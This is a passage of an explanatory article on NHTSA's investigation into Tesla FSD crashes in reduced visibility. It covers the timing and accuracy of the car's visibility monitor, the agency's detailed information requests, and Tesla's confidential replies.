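Tesla began working on an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts in time, so the update might have prevented fewer than three. Tesla may also have designed the update with some of these crashes in mind, in which case the result would tend to overstate its effect on other crashes. Even if the nine were a random sample of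 such crashes, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%.

NHTSA raised concerns about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated" in the document that opened the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

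The true number of crashes could be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Separately, NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes numerous Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash.

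### A test plan without pass marks

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. Several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), amount to a test plan for a visibility monitor. Tesla must list the conditions in which FSD recognises a problem but keeps driving, those in which it hands control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise at all. The last list will probably be incomplete, because Tesla can include only the blind spots it has found. For each condition that leads to a handover, and for each level of severity, NHTSA wants to know the time

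- from when the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay on;
- from detection until the driver gets an alert; and
- from the alert until FSD switches off.

Tesla must also describe any braking or steering before FSD switches off. It must report the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with physical measurements such as visibility range. With those figures, engineers could compare the fog density at which perception starts to fail with the density at which the monitor raises an alarm. Sinha and colleagues set their monitor's threshold in a similar way.

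NHTSA does not specify a maximum for any of these times and says only that the driver needs "sufficient time to respond". As a rough example, suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second enters fog with a stopped vehicle ahead. The driver takes 2.5 seconds to react to an alert and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car travels 75 metres before the driver brakes and another 64 metres while braking. To avoid a collision, the system must recognise the fog and issue the alert while the car is still at least about 139 metres from the stopped vehicle.

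| Distance to the stopped vehicle | Time for detection and alert at 30 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Too late | 1.1 s |
| 150 m | 0.4 s | 3.6 s |
| 200 m | 2.0 s | 6.1 s |
| 300 m | 5.4 s | 11.1 s |

Cai and Koutsoukos's delay of 0.66 seconds in simulated rain would be short enough in six of these eight cases. A running total that takes 20 seconds, as in the earlier example with correlated images, would be too slow in all of them. At 100 metres and the higher speed, even an instant alert would come too late, so the car would have to recognise the fog before reaching it. This is one reason to start timing when the fog comes into view, as NHTSA does.

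A warning is also useful only if someone is there to receive it, so a driverless car has to slow down or stop by itself when the monitor raises an alarm. In May 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla how its planned robotaxis would react to poor visibility, Reuters reported in *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025).

### Thresholds, training images and a missing chime

The July requests also cover two versions of the monitor's software, named "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA asks for the threshold, the number of images in the training, validation and test sets, and how many of them show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct acceptances. Those four numbers are enough to calculate the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which the crash reports lack. However, NHTSA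 does not explicitly ask Tesla to split them by condition, so the overall catch rate could be good even if the monitor often misses dust.

Tesla must also describe any changes since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and any effect of those changes on how often the system fails to detect poor visibility. Tesla's answer could show whether it accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, which NHTSA's request alone does not establish.

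In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message, even if the monitor detected the fog as quickly as before. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers.

Tesla has also changed how it processes the cameras' signals. In April 2025, it said that a new capability called "direct photon-counting" eliminated the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA asks which cars have it and whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds because of it. The old thresholds may no longer fit the newly processed signals. Better processing would help less in dense fog than in glare, because little light from distant objects reaches the camera in fog.

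NHTSA has also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the document's name that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects situations cameras miss. That is plausible, but the document's contents are not public.

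### Tesla's confidential replies

Tesla's answers were originally due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and false detections. The August 12 deadline still applied to the requests about detection times, training images and algorithms.

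As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public version of these answers, no recall and no decision to close the case. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article published on a Chinese financial site on December 5, still treated the investigation as open. It also reports that a November 2026 release of FSD changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather. Slowing down automatically would give the monitor and the driver more time.

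Tesla's answers to NHTSA may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own cars. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says that no public version of a later reply is available because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge also allowed Tesla to keep the narratives and the hardware and software versions in its crash reports confidential, but was not convinced that the same applies to data on the operational design domain.

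Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the degradation detection system is an input monitor in the strict sense. NHTSA's questions about "classification thresholds" and "scene tags" suggest a classifier trained on labeled examples of poor visibility rather than a monitor that detects unfamiliar images. But NHTSA also asks whether the system relies on confidence scores, which could come from the perception network itself.

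### Common on the road, perhaps rare in the data

NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation", so Tesla can hardly attribute the failures to conditions that its cars almost never encounter. These conditions could still be rare in the monitor's training data, and the counts that NHTSA requested would help settle whether they are. If Tesla had thousands of varied examples of glare and dust, a high threshold or a slow alert would be a more likely explanation than a shortage of data.

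Drivers may also have expected too much of FSD. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA suspected that some did not know they were responsible for deciding whether conditions were suitable for FSD (choosing its operational design domain). That responsibility makes the driver a kind of domain monitor. Tesla's public statements may have made it harder for drivers to judge conditions. The July letter quotes a company post stating that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this is accurate.

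### Why nine crashes give no miss rate

Crash reports rarely include a monitor's successes, because a driver who gets a timely warning usually avoids the crash. Suppose one in every 1,000 missed warnings leads to a crash and a timely warning always prevents one. If Tesla cars enter poor visibility 100,000 times, a monitor that misses 9% of these cases will lead to nine crashes on average. If they enter it only 10,000 times, a monitor that misses 90% will lead to the same average. Nine reports of crashes without a timely warning could therefore come from either monitor.

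NHTSA has asked Tesla how far its cars drive each month with FSD switched on, but not how far they drive in fog, dust or glare. Even complete answers may therefore not show how often the cars encountered conditions that warranted a warning.

The agency's definition of a relevant crash also excludes some early warnings. FSD must have been on at some point in the 15 seconds before the crash, compared with 30 seconds in the 2024 letter. If the monitor alerts a driver who immediately takes over but crashes in fog 20 seconds later, the crash no longer counts. This definition is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but it makes late warnings look more typical than they are.
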